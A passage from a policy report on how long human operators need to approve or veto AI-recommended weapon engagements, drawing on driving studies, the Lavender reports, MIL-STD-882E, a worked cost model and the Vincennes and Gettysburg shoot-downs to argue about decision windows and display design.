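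The study provides even less support for a minimum of three seconds. Its only clip shorter than three seconds lasted one second, and no clip lasted five. In an earlier pilot, seven people watched traffic and pressed a key when they felt safe to take over. The shortest time was three seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. But how ready people feel is a poor guide to how much they have understood. In the main experiment, participants who thought they had too little time did not necessarily perform worse.

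The drivers also had an easier task than a weapon operator. Lu's team and Viteznik both use Mica Endsley's model, which divides situation awareness into perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. Lu's team accepts that its experiment mostly tested perception. The participants did not have to work out which cars mattered or decide what to do. An operator has to work out what matters, decide what to do and judge whether the attack is permissible.

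The conditions also favoured quick understanding. The participants were young, came from an engineering university, knew that they would have to reproduce each scene, and had no other task. The researchers therefore warn that their results may underestimate how long drivers need. Air defence crews, by contrast, can spend long, dull periods on watch before they suddenly have to act. Hawley recalls that in 2004 Major General Michael Vane, whose command included the Army's air defence school, asked how to keep crews alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic".

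Lu and colleagues decline to recommend a general warning time for drivers, because the time needed depends so much on the traffic. This does not rule out a legal minimum, which only has to exclude windows that are too short for anyone. Harder cases can be given longer windows. The experiment did not look for such a minimum.

Other driving research gives the five-second figure somewhat better support. Lu and colleagues describe an experiment by Mok and others in which few drivers got safely past a hazard with two seconds' warning, while those with five or eight seconds did considerably better. Another simulator study, *Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*, gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds before a hidden hazard. Lu and colleagues report that drivers needed at least eight seconds to detect a possible pedestrian hazard as accurately as people who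 had been driving all along. Five seconds may therefore be enough to avoid an obvious hazard but too short to notice a hidden one. Noticing a civilian inside a vehicle that the software has classed as military is more like noticing a hidden hazard.

Response times also vary widely between people. EE World describes research by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control of a car when nothing was urgent. Some of the slower drivers may have taken longer than necessary, so the range does not show how much time they needed. Still, a decision window based on the average operator would be too short for many others. The article likewise argues that car designers should accommodate the full range of response times.

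The ten-second upper limit comes from *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification* (Bryant and Smith, 2011). In the paper's second experiment, 24 people each played an infantry soldier in a computer simulation. Figures appeared one at a time, and the participants had to shoot enemies and spare friends. They could consult a hand-held map that marked friendly soldiers with blue dots. In some rounds the map was up to date, and in others it showed where friendly soldiers had been ten seconds earlier.

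When the map was out of date, participants shot many more friendly soldiers. They hit enemies about as often as before, over 90 percent of the time. Telling them about the delay did not help. They also became more inclined to shoot in general, perhaps because a figure with no blue dot beside it looked like an enemy.

This experiment varied the age of the information and kept the time for decisions the same. Nobody had to wait ten seconds before firing, so the result does not show that a ten-second decision window causes errors. The researchers call their choice of ten seconds "somewhat arbitrary" and say they expected to test shorter and longer delays. The finding does support updating the picture of the target while the operator decides, since a long window would be of little use if the operator spent it looking at an old position.

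Neither study asked people to approve or veto an attack under different time limits. A better test would give trained operators a series of proposed attacks, some of them wrong, vary the time limit between perhaps 3 and 60 seconds, and measure the share of wrong proposals they stopped at each limit. Until someone runs such a test, five seconds is a policy choice that the evidence only loosely supports.

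### Ten seconds and five seconds

The five-second window that the proposal would allow is also hard to reconcile with one of the proposal's own arguments. Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that when an engagement takes ten seconds or less, the operator cannot process a recommendation and override it, so the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless.

The group answers that five seconds is necessary but not sufficient. It describes the number as the lower end of the range in which human judgement is possible, and says that operators also need training, a display that shows why the machine made its recommendation, and commanders who expect them to question the machine. Viteznik likewise claims only that a five-second window would make a solution possible, not that it would have saved the Tornado.

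This does not remove the contradiction, though it is a good reply to anyone who thinks the group considers five seconds enough. Training and better displays can help only if the window is long enough for a well-trained operator with a good display to use. If ten seconds is too short for any operator to override the machine, so is five. The group itself writes that no amount of training or interface design can make up for a window that is too short.

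The two numbers could be consistent if they cover different intervals. The group's ten seconds for the Tornado run from the detection of the target to the missile's impact, while its five-second minimum runs from the machine's recommendation to the engagement. Tracking and the interceptor's flight might use most of the ten seconds and leave the operator two or three to decide, so a five-second minimum would give the operator more time. But the group does not make this distinction, and it calls both intervals a window.

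The ten-second figure is doubtful, because the British inquiry found that the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. If the inquiry is right, the crew had about 12 times the proposed minimum and still made its mistake. The accident would then be better evidence for the group's other demands, such as training operators to question the machine, than for a minimum decision time.

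A short minimum could still be useful. It would prohibit designs in which the recommendation and the authorisation are nearly simultaneous. Inspectors could check compliance with a clock, whereas compliance with a requirement for "appropriate" human judgement is harder to check. Anyone who wanted a faster weapon would also have to justify it through a waiver or an exclusion. These are good reasons to have some minimum, but they would apply almost equally well to a minimum of four seconds or eight.

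### Lavender

The Lavender reports describe a case in which no incoming weapon limited the time for a decision. On 3 April 2024 +972 and Local Call, Israeli sister publications (Fortune, 2024), reported that the Israeli military was using software called Lavender to identify people in Gaza for assassination. Lavender, which is not itself a weapon, marked people as suspected members of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and officers then decided whether to authorise an attack. In the terms used here, this was an approval scheme.

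One source in the investigation said that officers often acted as a "rubber stamp" and normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, according to an extract in Longreads (2024). They used the time to check that the person was male. Early in the war, the army reportedly did not require officers to examine the intelligence behind the machine's choice. Common Dreams quotes a source called B., who said that a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

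The Israeli military disputes this account of the human role. It confirms that its intelligence officers use AI, but says the software's output is only advisory and that people make the key decisions, according to a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). This response does not cover how long those decisions take, so both accounts could be true if an officer made every final decision and spent 20 seconds on it.

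The articles all draw on one investigation and its unnamed sources, so they do not independently confirm one another. The 20-second figure comes from one person's description of normal practice, not from a log of decisions. It may not apply to every unit or to later stages of the war.

If the figure is roughly right, the reviews were probably short because there were so many names. Suspects were at home, so an officer who took ten minutes would usually still have had a target. The investigation reported that the army had marked tens of thousands of people. For 30,000 people, for example, one officer would need about 167 hours at 20 seconds each. At ten minutes each, the work would take 5,000 hours, or about a month for 20 officers working eight hours a day. An army that wants longer reviews can assign more reviewers or accept fewer strikes.

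More time would not have helped much if the officers had still checked only that the target was male. The investigation reported that Lavender was wrong about 10 percent of the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. Checking the target's sex could catch a woman marked by mistake, but not a man whom the software had wrongly linked to an armed group. To catch that error, officers would have to look at the evidence for the link.

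Lavender also shows that a five-second minimum would guarantee little. A 20-second review is four times the proposed minimum and well past the seven seconds at which Americans for Responsible Innovation sees returns beginning to diminish. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026), a US Army lawyer, makes a related criticism of the phrase "human in the loop", which sets no threshold for how much a person has to contribute. He would judge human control across the whole process of developing, selecting and engaging targets. His approach would cover the decision to skip the intelligence review, which a timer on the final approval would not, but it would be harder to write into a statute and to enforce.

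### Faster targeting in 2025 and 2026

American officials have been trying to shorten the whole process of finding and attacking targets. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told senators in 2020 that the military should move from humans in the loop to humans on the loop so that it could decide at the "speed of relevance". In 2024 Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. DiNapoli cites both statements and a US Air Force exercise, reported in July 2025, that paired people with AI in an "accelerated kill chain". The Air Force said the exercise was meant to measure how the machine could support human decision-makers without replacing them.

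In January 2026 the Pentagon published an AI strategy that called for adoption at "wartime speed", according to Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group also cites reports that US forces used commercial AI, mainly Anthropic's Claude, in the war against Iran. Claude ran inside the Maven Smart System, which processes intelligence and helps analysts find targets. Analysts said automated targeting let US forces strike at a pace that people alone could not have sustained.

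These accounts show that the pace rose, but they give no figures for how long anyone spent on each target. Software that saves hours of searching through video can give reviewers more time for each target if commanders let people spend some of those hours on checking, or less time if commanders use the hours to produce more targets. Suppose a team of ten reviews 50 targets in a ten-hour shift, so each target gets two hours of one person's time. If software raises the number to 1,000 and the team stays the same size, each target gets six minutes.

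There are signs that the checking did not keep up in Iran. Americans for Responsible Innovation refers to documented targeting errors in the same operations, and says it is unclear whether analysts had the capacity to assess the machine's recommendations. On 11 March 2026, senators wrote to Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, to ask about the bombing of a school and other civilian casualties. This evidence does not establish that AI caused any particular error, or that a longer review would have prevented it. To find out, investigators would need records of when each recommendation appeared, when a person opened it and when they approved it.

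## Setting the window by the severity of the consequences

A single minimum decision time would be the same for a truck on an empty road and a bus in a town. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes a five-second minimum and would let commanders require more time when an attack is hard to reverse, when many civilians are nearby, or when the type of target is easy to mistake. The group gives no figures for these longer windows. Setting them requires estimating how bad each possible error would be, how likely it is, and how much a few more seconds would help prevent it.

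### What makes an error severe

Deaths are the easiest part of severity to count, and either a wrongful engagement or a missed one can cause them. Let *W* be the harm from a wrongful engagement and *M* the harm from a missed one. If a loitering munition hits a family car, *W* includes the deaths of everyone inside. If it doesn't strike a rocket launcher, *M* includes the deaths the rockets cause. An estimate that covers only the people near the target omits *M*.

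Reversibility affects both how long an operator has to decide and how serious an error is. An operator who can recall a munition during the first 25 seconds of a 30-second dive gains 25 seconds to think without delaying the attack. A later chance to strike an escaped vehicle lowers M.

An error can do far more harm by escalating a conflict than through the deaths it directly causes. Shooting down another country's patrol aircraft might kill two people and start a war. According to a paper on The Forge, an Australian Defence website, errors between people and automated systems can escalate a conflict, especially when the other side takes them for deliberate acts. Failing to stop an attack can also lead to escalation, since a government that loses a ship may feel bound to retaliate.

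It is less clear that an operator's veto can contain escalation. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law warns that opposing AI systems could react to each other faster than people can follow, as trading programs did in the "flash crash" of 2010. The centre argues that human involvement may only delay the escalation or add to the confusion unless every side can halt its systems. A long window is therefore more useful before the first shot of a crisis than after many shots have been fired.

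Uncertainty about the target affects how likely an error is, not how bad it would be. Hitting a school bus is equally terrible whether the software had put the probability that it was a troop carrier at 60 or 99 percent. A better sensor can reduce the uncertainty but not the harm an error would do, so uncertainty and severity are easier to handle as separate quantities.

### The system-safety standard

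US weapon engineers already have a formal way to combine severity with human control. The Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-882E*, first issued in 2012, sets out how programmes should find and reduce hazards in the equipment they build. The current edition, as of June 2026, is the Air Force's *MIL-STD-882E Change 1* (2023). According to Pentagon slides published by NDIA, a defence-industry association, the change was part of a plan to reduce civilian harm. The tables described here come from the 2012 text.

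The standard has four severity categories. An error is "catastrophic" if it could kill someone, and "critical" if it could cause permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital. The other two categories cover lesser injuries, and all four also cover damage to property and the environment. Engineers then classify the software by how much control it has over the hardware and whether anyone can intervene. The severity category and the software's classification together determine how thoroughly engineers must check the software, with level 1 the most demanding.

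| Software control category | Closest weapon arrangement | Level if an error could kill | Level if an error could injure seriously |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Acts with no possibility of safe intervention | Attack with no chance to object | 1 | 1 |
| 2. Acts, but leaves time for safe intervention | Veto scheme with a usable window | 1 | 2 |
| 3. Needs a controller to complete the command, and has independent back-ups | Approval scheme | 2 | 3 |
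| 4. Only informs a decision | Planning aid | 3 | 4 |

The second column is an approximate match and is not part of the standard. At level 1, engineers must analyse the software's requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Level 2 omits the analysis of the code, and level 3 also omits the analysis of the design. Level 4 requires only safety testing.

The time available to intervene affects the level only when the worst possible result is an injury. If the software could kill, categories 1 and 2 both fall under level 1. The severity scale also doesn't distinguish between lethal strikes, since it rates an error as catastrophic whether it could kill one person or 290. These choices are reasonable for deciding how carefully to test software, but they don't help an operator or commander decide which strike needs a longer review.

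One definition in category 2 is closer to a rule about decision windows. It covers displays that require an operator to act immediately when the time available is at most the time needed for an adequate response. An approval console that presents targets too late for anyone to judge them might therefore belong in category 2 and require stricter checks than its approval button would lead one to expect. The standard does not specify a number of seconds for this comparison.

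It also ranks ways of reducing a hazard. Removing the hazard by design comes first, then engineered features that interrupt an accident, then warnings, and finally procedures and training. Programmes should avoid relying on procedures and training alone for a catastrophic hazard. A veto that depends on an alert and a trained operator ranks low, which is a reason not to treat a longer window as a substitute for a better classifier.

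### Sending graver strikes to higher commanders

For planned strikes, the US military adjusts who decides according to the potential harm. In *collateral damage estimation*, planners estimate the civilian harm that different weapons would cause and recommend ways to reduce it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, as quoted in The Cipher Brief, says that the military has procedures for referring attacks to more senior commanders when the risk of incidental harm is higher. Commanders also keep lists of sensitive objects that nobody may attack without further review or higher approval.

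Specialist analysts make the estimates. The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) qualify them in a five-day course, whose syllabus cites a July 2024 edition of the governing instruction. For some years, commanders also had a *non-combatant casualty cut-off value*, a number of expected civilian deaths that limited which strikes they could approve themselves. Defense Daily reported that the value left US doctrine in 2018. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch told the newspaper that without something like it, nothing forces a discussion of how many civilian casualties are acceptable.

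A senior commander may have more experience, more staff and a wider view of the political risk, but reaching one takes time. In 2025 the Trump administration let high-ranking officers strike designated terrorist groups without White House approval. According to Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025), the change was partly a response to military leaders' complaints that the old process was too slow for targets that might disappear. An official told CBS News that it could weaken these groups faster but also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian deaths. In 2026 more than a dozen current and former national security personnel, nearly all anonymous, told ProPublica that the administration had lowered the authorisation level for lethal force.

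Referring the decision upwards therefore suits the vehicle case, where a munition can circle while someone makes a call, but is useless for the ship with 38 seconds to spare. A more senior officer also may not have more time to consider each decision. A general who receives 50 referrals an hour has 72 seconds for each.

### Oktenli's proposal

Burak Oktenli, who researches how to control the authority of autonomous systems, wants to build the adjustment into the weapon itself. In a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point, he proposes that a weapon's authority to take a given action should depend on what the action could harm. A drone could reposition itself or collect more sensor data without approval, because the stakes are low and the action is reversible. A loitering munition about to strike near protected civilian infrastructure would need a person's explicit approval.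 If the system rated its own inputs as less reliable, it would leave more of the decision to a person.

Oktenli would enforce these permissions with a mechanism outside the AI model, preferably anchored in separate hardware, so that an enemy could not make the weapon fire just by deceiving the model. Before a high-stakes action, the system would wait a limited time for approval and abort if none came. He does not specify how long the system should wait or list the criticality levels.

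His DARPA proposal, *Quantifying the Sim-to-Real Governance Gap*, has four permission levels, from full autonomy down to disabled motors, but they depend on how far the system trusts its sensors, not on the target. Oktenli, who holds provisional patents on the method, reports that it took unsafe actions 3.4 percent of the time in 350 simulated runs, against 42.3 percent for a simple on-off threshold. He next proposes 75 runs with a small wheeled robot, in which an unsafe action means exceeding a speed or turning limit. Such tests can show whether the permissions work mechanically, but not whether a person given the decision would stop a wrongful strike.

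The proposal is easiest to apply when W is high and M is low, as with a parked truck beside a hospital. It is harder to apply when a rocket launcher beside the same hospital is about to fire on a barracks. Both strikes risk irreversible harm, so both would need approval, but waiting is much more dangerous in the second case. In a later article for the Modern War Institute, Oktenli writes that a short-range defence under mass attack needs different rules from a munition near civilians, and that requirements should "specify the process, not dictate one number". He was discussing how a weapon regains permission to fire after jamming, but the same reasoning applies to decision windows.

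No published rule appears to assign a number of seconds to each level of severity, although classified rules of engagement may do so. In 2020 *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* called for guidelines on when a person with very little time may override a weapon. Such guidelines are still needed in 2026. An article on The Cove, an Australian Army website, describes commanders who must judge AI-derived targets "on a clock that closes in ninety seconds", and criticizes Australia's AI policy of March 2026 for setting principles without an operational standard. In the United States, a House bill of July 2026 would require human oversight or approval for intentionally lethal uses of AI-enabled weapons, according to Small Wars Journal's *Human Judgment at Machine Speed* (2026). That requirement would treat lethal force differently from non-lethal force, but would not by itself distinguish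 lethal strikes by severity.

### A model of the best window

A simple model shows what such a rule would have to weigh. The model is this report's own, and its numbers are invented. It assumes a veto scheme with a window of *t* seconds. Three more quantities are needed:

- *p* is the chance that the target is right.
- *v(t)* is the chance that the operator vetoes a wrong attack within t seconds.
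- *q(t)* is the chance that waiting t seconds forfeits a right attack, for example because the vehicle has driven away.

The best window is the t that makes this expected cost as small as possible:

(1 − p) × W × (1 − v(t)) + p × M × q(t)

The first part is the expected harm from wrongful engagements that nobody stops, which falls as the window gets longer. The second is the expected harm from missed engagements, which rises.

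Suppose that p is 0.9 and that v(t) = 1 − e^(−t/10). The operator then catches 63 percent of wrong attacks within 10 seconds, 86 percent within 20 and 95 percent within 30. Suppose also that the target is equally likely to disappear at any moment in the next minute, so q(t) = t/60. Waiting is worthwhile until one more second does as much expected harm through lost targets as it prevents through caught errors. With these numbers, that happens at t = 10 × ln(W ÷ 1.5M), where ln is the natural logarithm.

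The table gives the best window for three values of p. A zero means that any delay would cost more than it saved.

| W/M | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 | p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 s | 3 s | 0 s |
| 10 | 32 s | 19 s | 0 s |
| 20 | 39 s | 26 s | 2 s |

The best window lengthens slowly as severity increases. Doubling W/M adds about 7 seconds wherever the window is above zero, because the operator catches the easy errors early and fewer with each further second. At p = 0.9, the best window cuts the expected loss by more than half compared with attacking at once if W/M is 10, but by only about 3 percent if W/M is 2.

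The probability p that the target is right matters at least as much as severity. At a ratio of 20, raising p from 0.9 to 0.99 shortens the best window from 26 seconds to 2. Using the weapon's own confidence as p is therefore dangerous, because a confident mistake would get the least scrutiny. A window based on Patriot's classification of the British Tornado, for example, would have been short. The weapon's record would give a safer estimate. In 2003, US Patriots shot down friendly aircraft in two of 11 engagements, which gives a p of about 0.82 and a best window of 26 seconds at a ratio of 10.

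The shape of v also matters, and nobody has measured it for weapon operators. Americans for Responsible Innovation holds that people understand almost nothing in the first three seconds. If an operator catches no errors in that time and then improves as before, the best choice at p = 0.9 is no window until W/M reaches about 3, where it jumps to about 10 seconds. A five-second window would never be best under these assumptions, because the operator would spend most of it getting oriented.

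The model assumes that the operator never vetoes a right attack, handles one target at a time and doesn't slow down when given more time. It also assumes that the weapon always waits for the full window, although a button for immediate approval would reduce the harm caused by waiting, and that no new evidence arrives to change p. It treats W and M as single known numbers, but a real commander would have to guess at both and might disagree with a lawyer about how to compare a civilian's life with a soldier's. Finally, the model assumes that the weapon attacks if nobody answers, but whether it should do so is a separate choice.

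### Severe harm with little time

A graver decision does not always warrant a longer window, because delay can be grave too. Suppose an unidentified aircraft is closing on a warship. It may be an attacker that would kill 300 sailors, or an airliner with 300 people on board. W and M are both enormous, but W/M is only 1. At p = 0.9 the model's best window is zero, and it would still be zero if each error killed three people instead of 300. If the crew thinks an airliner is as likely as an attacker, p is 0.5 and the best window is about 18 seconds. The window is longer because the crew is less sure of the target, even though the possible death toll is the same.

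The model can set too short a window because it is built on the assumption that every second of waiting carries some risk of losing the target. In the ship's time budget, the crew loses nothing by waiting until the last moment that still leaves time for an interceptor to work and for a second shot. If that moment is 38 seconds away, the best window is the full 38 seconds at any ratio. Severity then matters only when the crew considers giving up the second shot for more time. A real deadline is less certain, since an unidentified aircraft could launch a missile from further away than the crew expects.

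Cases that are both urgent and severe are not rare. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) argues that speed, large numbers of targets and broken communications make autonomy useful but also weaken human oversight. It also argues that the risk of unintended attacks and escalation is highest when operators have lost contact with a weapon and cannot recall it. A rule that lengthens the window with severity would therefore require the longest windows in some of the situations where operators have the least time to decide.

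Commanders can avoid part of this problem by judging severity before the weapon is launched. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), Michael Carey, president of the American Society for AI, proposes dividing the battlefield into map cells, each with a risk rating, a limit on autonomy and an expiry time. A suitably certified drone could attack a defined class of targets by itself in a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, but it would need a higher certification or direct human control in a cell with a hospital. The drone would store the map on board so that it could obey the limits without a radio link. When a cell's permission expired, the drone would switch to its most restrictive mode.

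This gives people minutes or hours to think about severity, where an operator would have seconds. It also uses a judgement about a place to decide what happens to a particular vehicle. If a family drives into an empty cell, the rating becomes wrong, and the drone may have no way to report the change. Carey acknowledges that keeping the ratings right as the battle moves "is the real work". Short expiry times would help, but staff would have to renew the ratings more often. His claim that human approval of each attack is "effectively dead" goes further than his evidence, since he accepts that it remains workable with fibre-optic drones and in areas without jamming.

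### Time with nothing to check

A long window helps only if the operator can find the error. The model so far assumes that a patient operator eventually catches every wrong attack. Suppose instead that the console shows only a label and a confidence score, and that the operator would catch at most 20 percent of wrong attacks even with unlimited time. At p = 0.9 and W/M = 10, the best window then drops from 19 seconds to 3 and reduces the expected loss by less than 1 percent compared with attacking at once. A 19-second window would increase the expected loss by about 11 percent, because the harm from losing more right targets would outweigh the benefit of the few extra vetoes.

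The reported reviews of Lavender's targets, in which officers checked only that the person was male, came close to this. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini, in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, attribute the loss of human control over AI-supported decisions to a combination of time pressure, people's cognitive limits and the opacity of the systems. A longer window relieves the time pressure, but the operator still depends on what the display shows.

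## What the operator should be shown

To decide whether this weapon should attack this target now, the operator needs to know what the system has classified the target as, the evidence for and against that classification, who else the weapon might hit, how much time is left, and what the weapon will do if the operator presses nothing. A console can show far more than this, but an operator with 38 seconds will read only part of what it shows.

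The three levels of situation awareness in Mica Endsley's model (perception, comprehension and projection) give these items an order.

| Level | What the operator needs to know | Ship | Loitering munition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | What the sensors have picked up, how long ago, and which sensors are faulty | Speed, height, course, transponder reply | Latest camera image and its age |
| Comprehension | What the target probably is, what doesn't fit, and who is near it | Closing fast, but climbing and inside an air corridor | Shaped like an army truck, but it stopped at a market |
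| Projection | Where everything will be at impact, when the window closes, and what happens then | Gun fires in 20 seconds unless stopped | Truck reaches houses in four minutes; no attack unless approved |

Projection, meaning an estimate of where people and vehicles will be when the munition arrives, is easy to leave out because sensors measure only the present. During a 30-second dive, a car travelling at 60 km/h covers 500 metres and a person on foot covers about 40. A count of the bystanders near the target truck may therefore be wrong by the time the munition arrives, so the operator also needs to see who is moving towards the truck.

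Designers can also forget to show the default action, because they already know it. A bare countdown looks the same whether the weapon will attack or do nothing when time runs out. A single line, such as "fires in 14 seconds unless you stop it", makes the default clear.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airfield. The crew came to believe the airliner was an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. The Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) concluded that the ship's sensors had collected accurate data, and that the data showed the airliner climbing steadily.

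The first mistake was labelling the airliner an F-14. Soon after take-off, an operator picked up a single military IFF reply and attached it to the airliner. His equipment received replies from a distance that he set by hand, and the setting did not follow the target he had selected. He had set it over the airfield, so the reply may well have come from a military aircraft on the ground. The ship's main radar system recorded only a civil code from the airliner. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, and a sailor checked the timetable but found no match. In *The Fog of War* (2018), the naval historian Samuel Cox attributes the sailor's failure to find the flight to the dark control room, a time-zone difference and the flight's late departure.

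The second mistake was about altitude. In the last 20 to 30 seconds before Captain Will Rogers decided to fire, the sailor responsible for the air picture began reporting that the aircraft was descending, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The officer who relayed his reports to Rogers had the same reading in front of him and did not look at it. Rogers's large screens showed a flat map, which he had set to follow the gunboats, and speed and altitude appeared only when someone called them up on a smaller screen, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Report to Show Human Error in Downing of Airbus, ABC Says*. He therefore learned the altitude trend by voice, in a room where people were shouting.

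There are two explanations for the false reports. A Navy medical team suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress misperceives evidence to fit what they already expect. Cox describes a mix-up over track numbers. The computers had changed the airliner's number from 4474 to 4131, which another ship was using for it, and had reassigned 4474 to a US Navy jet that was descending towards its carrier. Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. *The Vicennes incident*, a study in the Naval Postgraduate School's archive, treats this swap as only a possible cause. The swap would explain the reported speed, since the airliner was flying at about 360 knots, but not why an officer failed to check his own console, so both explanations may be partly right.

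Senior officers disagreed about whether the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it was unlikely to have determined the decision to fire, because an unidentified aircraft was still closing on the ship and not answering its warnings. Events aboard the frigate USS Sides are some evidence against Crowe's view. Its captain, David Carlson, was watching the same aircraft. He noticed that it was climbing and giving off no fighter radar signals, then aimed his missile radar at it to see whether it would react. It did not, and he concluded it was an airliner. Carlson had an easier job than Rogers, who was in a gun battle, but he had time to identify the aircraft correctly. He kept his conclusion to himself because he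 assumed that Vincennes, with its more advanced radar, had better information.

Crowe nevertheless wanted the displays changed. He recommended studying a way to show "ascending" or "descending" on the large screens, and putting the vital data there so that officers did not have to look back and forth between displays.

### The Navy's TADMUS displays

Navy researchers studied the problem in a programme called Tactical Decision Making Under Stress (TADMUS). They first tested experienced officers on existing equipment in simulated coastal operations. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996) report in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system* that this equipment served the officers poorly. Most of the recorded errors were omissions, such as failing to take a defensive measure or overlooking an important contact. The researchers blamed how much the officers had to keep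 in their heads.

*Decision Support for Tactical Decision Making Under Stress* (Hutchins, Kelly and Morrison) describes the display that the programme built for a ship's captain and tactical action officer. Its upper half is for quick decisions about a single contact. One panel plots the contact's speed, height, course and range over time, so the user can see that it is climbing without having to remember the previous reading. The plot also shows the greatest distance from which the contact could fire. Another panel lists the planned responses, such as warning the aircraft or jamming its radar, each with a bar marking the earliest and latest point at which that response would work. A moving pointer shows how close the contact has come.

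The lower half is for cases that allow more thought. It includes a panel that lists the evidence for a hypothesis, the evidence against it, and the assumptions needed to believe it. For Flight 655, the panel would have listed the single military IFF reply and the closing course as evidence for the hypothesis "attacking F-14", and the climb, the civil code and the lack of radar signals as evidence against it. To believe the hypothesis, the officers would have had to assume that an F-14 was attacking without its radar and while gaining height.

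Hutchins and colleagues distinguish a *command display*, which tells users what to do, from a *status display*, which shows them the situation that would justify doing it. They cite research by Andre and Wickens in which status displays led to a more accurate understanding. Users who see only a command have to infer the reasons for it. Officers who tried early versions of the TADMUS display also asked for the raw data whenever they were deciding whether to fire.

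The group reports that the finished prototype significantly improved experienced officers' decisions and that the officers liked it. The group gives no figures with this claim, and the display's designers also tested it. The result covers all six panels together, so it cannot show how much the list of counter-evidence contributed.

The laboratory set-up was also limited because a scenario generator fed data straight into the display. The officers therefore dealt with ambiguous contacts but not, as far as the description goes, with broken sensors. The display was also built around a fixed set of possible conclusions, which included "threat" and "non-threat" but not "the identification system is down".

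### USS Gettysburg

On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the US Navy cruiser Gettysburg fired at two F/A-18 Super Hornets as they returned to the carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The cruiser's crew had mistaken a Super Hornet for a Houthi missile, partly because of a faulty identification system. One missile destroyed the first jet after its crew had ejected, and a second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind the other jet.

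The Navy published a heavily redacted report of its investigation a year later. Gettysburg's IFF system had been failing intermittently, and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes sailors who had seen it show out-of-date replies or none. Link 16, the data network through which aircraft report their positions, had been down for about three hours that evening. The ship had also reduced its radar coverage to land a helicopter, and restored it only shortly before firing. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new watch team had just come on duty and did not know the IFF system was faulty. The jets appeared on the team's screens as "unknown". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigation's finding of an "expectation and false belief" that both systems were working.

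"Unknown" could have meant that a working system had challenged the aircraft and received no reply, or that the system was unable to get one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in five contacts approaching the carrier is a missile, which never answers, and the rest are friendly jets, which fail to answer a working IFF system 2 percent of the time. Silence then raises the probability of a missile from 20 percent to 93 percent. If the system is down half the time, a friendly jet will appear silent 51 percent of the time, and silence raises the probability of a missile only to 33 percent. A crew that does not know about the fault will still conclude that the contact is very probably a missile.

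A display can prevent this by distinguishing "no reply" from "not challenged" and "equipment faulty", and by showing when the system last identified a known friend correctly. The battery's crew might have given less weight to the British Tornado's failure to reply in 2003 if a warning had shown that the battery lacked the codes for one IFF mode. Cowen and Williams similarly recommend that automation show its supervisor when it is compensating for a fault, instead of appearing normal until it suddenly fails.

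The investigators attributed the accident only partly to display problems. They blamed the captain most, calling his decision "neither reasonable nor prudent" given all the information the crew had. They also found that sailors and officers had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology, according to Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025). The summary in U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) names poor joint training, a lack of "forceful backup" on the cruiser and weak cohesion in the strike group, but does not mention the faulty equipment. Yet the Navy has since spent more than $55 million fixing faults in Aegis, and one official told reporters that the IFF problem affected ships across the fleet.

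Some people had the right information. According to the report's timeline, at 11:25 p.m. a military lawyer with the strike group noticed friendly symbols on what others had identified as a missile. A voice on the radio said, "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times recounts that the strike group's battle watch captain gave no order to hold fire for almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement. Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, by a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, claims that a sailor on Gettysburg had identified the jet from its radar signals but reported it by pressing a button, and that the message got stuck in the computer. He wrote before the investigation came out and relied on people he does not name, so the claim is uncertain. If he is right, the sailor needed some sign that nobody had received the report.

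### Evidence that can change the decision

Gettysburg's crew lacked one fact, while Vincennes's crew had so much information that they overlooked the relevant part. More data on the screen would have helped only if it was the right data. One way to choose what to display is to ask whether any possible reading of an item would change what the operator does.

Suppose that a wrongful engagement is ten times as bad as a missed one. Attacking then does less expected harm than holding fire only if the chance that the target is military is above 10/11, or about 91 percent. The software has classified a vehicle as military, with a 95 percent chance of being right, and the operator has time for one more check.

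The first option is to run a second recognition program on the same image. It agrees with the first program 95 percent of the time when the vehicle is military. Because both programs learned from similar pictures, it also agrees 92 percent of the time when the first program has mistaken a civilian vehicle for a military one. The chance that the vehicle is military therefore stays at about 95 percent if the second program agrees and falls to 92 percent if it disagrees. The operator should attack in either case, so the check takes time without changing the decision.

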